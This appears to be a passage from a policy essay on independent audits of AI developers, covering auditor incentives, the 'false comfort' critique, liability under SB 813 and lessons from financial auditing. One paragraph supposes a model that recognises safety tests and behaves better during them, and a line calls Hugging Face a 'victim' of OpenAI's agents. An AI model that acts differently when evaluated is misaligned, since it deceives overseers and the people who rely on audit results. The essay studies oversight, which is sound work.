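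Changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked can make them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for a randomly chosen half of the factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much the payment alone contributed.

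Illinois could copy this without much new administration. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the law, so an amendment could let it collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. The small number of qualified auditors would be a bigger obstacle than the money.

### Whether audits give false comfort

Enron's investors would arguably have been more careful if nobody had audited its accounts. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued more generally that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of its actual work, so an organisation can pass an audit while doing its work badly. The same objection applies to the White House accord, because the outside auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", not whether those controls are adequate.

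Suppose a developer's framework requires 12 safety tests before release. The auditor confirms that staff ran all 12, recorded the results honestly and got the right signatures. If the model recognised most of the tests and behaved better during them, the auditor's report is true, but the model may still be dangerous. A hospital that reads "independently audited" on the developer's website is unlikely to realise that the audit didn't rule this out.

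A certificate can also protect a developer from lawsuits. The first version of SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. This is a great improvement, since people harmed by a certified model would otherwise have lost the right to sue because of an audit they had no part in.

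Business groups have objected that audits are premature. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers that a register of AI auditors without objective standards would "breed distrust". Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, supports outside checks but asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the AI auditors. Her firm would gain from accreditation, but her question is fair.

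Waiting for standards would probably be a mistake, because financial auditors developed some of their most important standards after failures. In 1938 the American drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $20 million of its assets, including stock in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork but had not tried to inspect the stock. The profession then made it standard practice to watch clients count their stock and to write to the clients' customers to confirm what they owed.

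Those two rules made auditors look at facts that the client did not control, and AI auditors will need equivalents. If a developer doesn't own the data centre, the cloud provider's bills could reveal a training run that the developer left out of its records. Hugging Face, the victim, had its own logs of what OpenAI's agents had done. An auditor can also compare the model that customers use with the one the developer supplied for testing, a check that Brundage and colleagues include at Level 2.

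Brundage and colleagues also answer the charge of false comfort by proposing that every report state its level of assurance and the assumptions behind it. The report would lapse when those assumptions stop being true, for example because the developer has changed the model. Illinois requires part of this, since its auditors must describe their methods and the information they reviewed. That description will often be more informative than the verdict. If an auditor writes that a company "substantially complied" after reading documents the company selected, the audit is only slightly better evidence than the company's own statement. The same verdict would be much stronger evidence from an auditor who had chosen the samples, questioned the engineers and checked the computing bills.
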